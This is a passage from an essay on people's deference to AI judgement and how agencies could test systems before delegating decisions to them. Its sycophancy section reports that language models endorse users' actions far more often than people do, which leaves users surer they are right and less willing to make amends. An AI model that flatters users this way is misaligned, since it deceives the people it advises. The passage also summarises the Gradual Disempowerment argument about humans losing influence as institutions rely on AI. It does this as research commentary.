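Participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at 62–63% on average, slightly too low to justify giving up the dollar even by this reasoning. Individual estimates varied, but people who gave up the dollar did not estimate clearly higher accuracy than people who kept it did. Naito and Shirado think the two groups differed in how they reasoned about the prediction.

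Participants treated the AI as an authority even though it had predicted nothing and the researchers had told them nothing about its accuracy. Those who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance of the technology does not explain this deference.

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each. When it always predicted "both", more people took both boxes as the rounds went on, which made the fixed prediction look more accurate. But 30.6% took only Box B in the last round, twice the share who did so with a random device in the second study.

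This is good evidence that believing an AI has foresight can change people's behaviour, but the experiment didn't involve judging people, and a human expert had a larger effect than AI did. It is conjecture that a jobseeker would stop applying for jobs after learning that an algorithm predicts she will stay unemployed. An employment agency that gives people such predictions could test this directly.

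### Chatbots as moral advisers

People also ask chatbots what they ought to do. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked 767 Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT, which had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The advice swayed them even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it.

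Chatbots have since become more convincing. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025), Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the ethics columnist of *The New York Times*. Someone may have good reasons to follow such advice, but the ratings don't measure whether it was right.

People can also prefer advice because it flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more, and some called it objective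 or fair.

This is an odd kind of deference because the user gets her own opinion back, and it does harm when she treats that opinion as a second, independent one. If both parties to a quarrel ask a chatbot, each may get what seems to be an impartial ruling in their favour. Even a chatbot with nothing to gain can produce answers that please its users if its training rewarded such answers, unlike the AI that Claudy's participants had imagined, which could not be charmed.

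### Losing influence one handover at a time

Handovers that each seem sensible might still be harmful together, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their view, companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI does more of this, institutions will need people less, and people will lose some of the leverage their participation gives them.

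Competition can push institutions to hand over authority without any AI seizing power. A company that refuses to automate loses business to one that does, and a government that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Losses of human influence in one area can also lead to losses in another. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on politics, and the resulting laws may favour further automation. By the time people want to reverse course, they may have too little influence left to do it.

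Officials in courts and agencies can refuse orders. A government that wants to deny benefits unlawfully needs many people to sign the denial letters, and some of them may object, leak documents or resign. If a program sends the letters, the government doesn't need those people. But officials also carry out unjust orders, and staff in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did a great deal of harm by hand.

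Critics reply that people don't have influence only because they are useful. Pensioners in democracies have plenty of political power without working, because they vote and own property. People could also use reliable AI advisers to spot the problem early and organise against it, and a gradual process would give them time. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting and property rights depend on institutions that may come to rely less on people.

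People's preferences could plausibly lead institutions to hand over authority too early or too widely, but no study has measured how likely this is or how much it has already happened. Findings about algorithmic judges support only parts of this explanation. People willingly accept some handovers, and light human review can make them comfortable with others. In several experiments they also resisted handovers, and the explanation has to account for that.

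### The case for delegating sooner

Refusing to delegate also harms people. Someone whose appeal sits in a backlog may miss rent, and a defendant with a biased or erratic judge gains nothing from that judge being human. In November 2026, Inforrm, a media law blog, published an essay titled *I would rather be judged by a robot*, and the evidence about human judges gives that preference some support.

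Sunstein's 2019 article *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* uses Kleinberg's bail study to argue that an algorithm can avoid a systematic human mistake, in this case giving too much weight to the current charge. No court has shown that it can match Kleinberg's most favourable simulation. If a county that jails 1,000 people a year could do so, about 420 of them would stay free with no increase in crime, and each year of delay would mean jailing about that many people unnecessarily.

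The legal scholar Eugene Volokh goes further in *Chief Justice Robots*, also from 2019. He proposes having experts compare opinions written by a program with those of human judges, without knowing which is which. If the program's opinions were at least as persuasive, he argues, people should accept it as a judge regardless of how it works, since they can't see inside a human judge's head either.

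Volokh's test is fair to the machine, but it assesses only one opinion at a time. An algorithm could write a persuasive opinion in every case and still reject one group's claims too often. Language models are especially good at persuasive writing, so an expert panel could mistake fluency for sound judgement. The test would be more useful if the experts also had the full case file and looked for mistakes across many cases.

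In the invented benefits agency, each year of delay would cause 400 extra mistakes, but delegating every decision would harm claimants with irregular earnings. The agency could leave those claimants to officials and delegate the rest straight away. The case for moving quickly is therefore strongest for the kinds of decisions on which the agency has already tested the algorithm, and the agency need not wait until the algorithm can handle all of them.

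### Tests to pass before delegating

Agencies that adopt a system too early and agencies that refuse one for too long both lack evidence of how well it works in practice. They can start by running the system with the officials, workload and files it will have in use. Experts should decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the system's answers or those of the current process. The system passes if its final decisions, after human review, contain at most as many serious mistakes as those of the process it would replace. Agreement with past rulings or a vendor's forecast is not enough.

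The agency then needs results for each group, which requires checking many cases. If experts find no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen cases, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. So finding no mistakes in 30 cases is compatible with a true rate of 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases. An agency that cannot check that many cases from a small group has a reason to leave that group to officials for now.

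Decision subjects should have a say separate from the general public's, because non-claimants were poor at guessing what claimants wanted. The agency should ask people who have been through the procedure, including those who lost, and tell them the real speed and error rates. Their answers need not be a veto, but if most claimants object to a system that makes fewer mistakes, the agency should find out what they think the system is missing before adopting it.

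A right of appeal passes only if it corrects mistakes in practice. To check this, the agency can take the decisions its experts found wrong and count how many of the people affected appealed and won. If only 12% did, as in the earlier example, the agency cannot rely on appeals to make up for a faulty system. The appeal body also needs the power to re-examine the facts, which Nevada's district courts lack.

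An agency can easily promise that it will take decisions back from a program if needed, but it can also easily lose the ability to do so. It can test that ability by switching the program off for a week every few months, having staff decide the cases unaided, and comparing their speed and mistakes with those from the previous test. If the backlog grows out of control or the mistakes increase, the agency has delegated more than it can take back, and it should rebuild its staff before extending the program to anything else.
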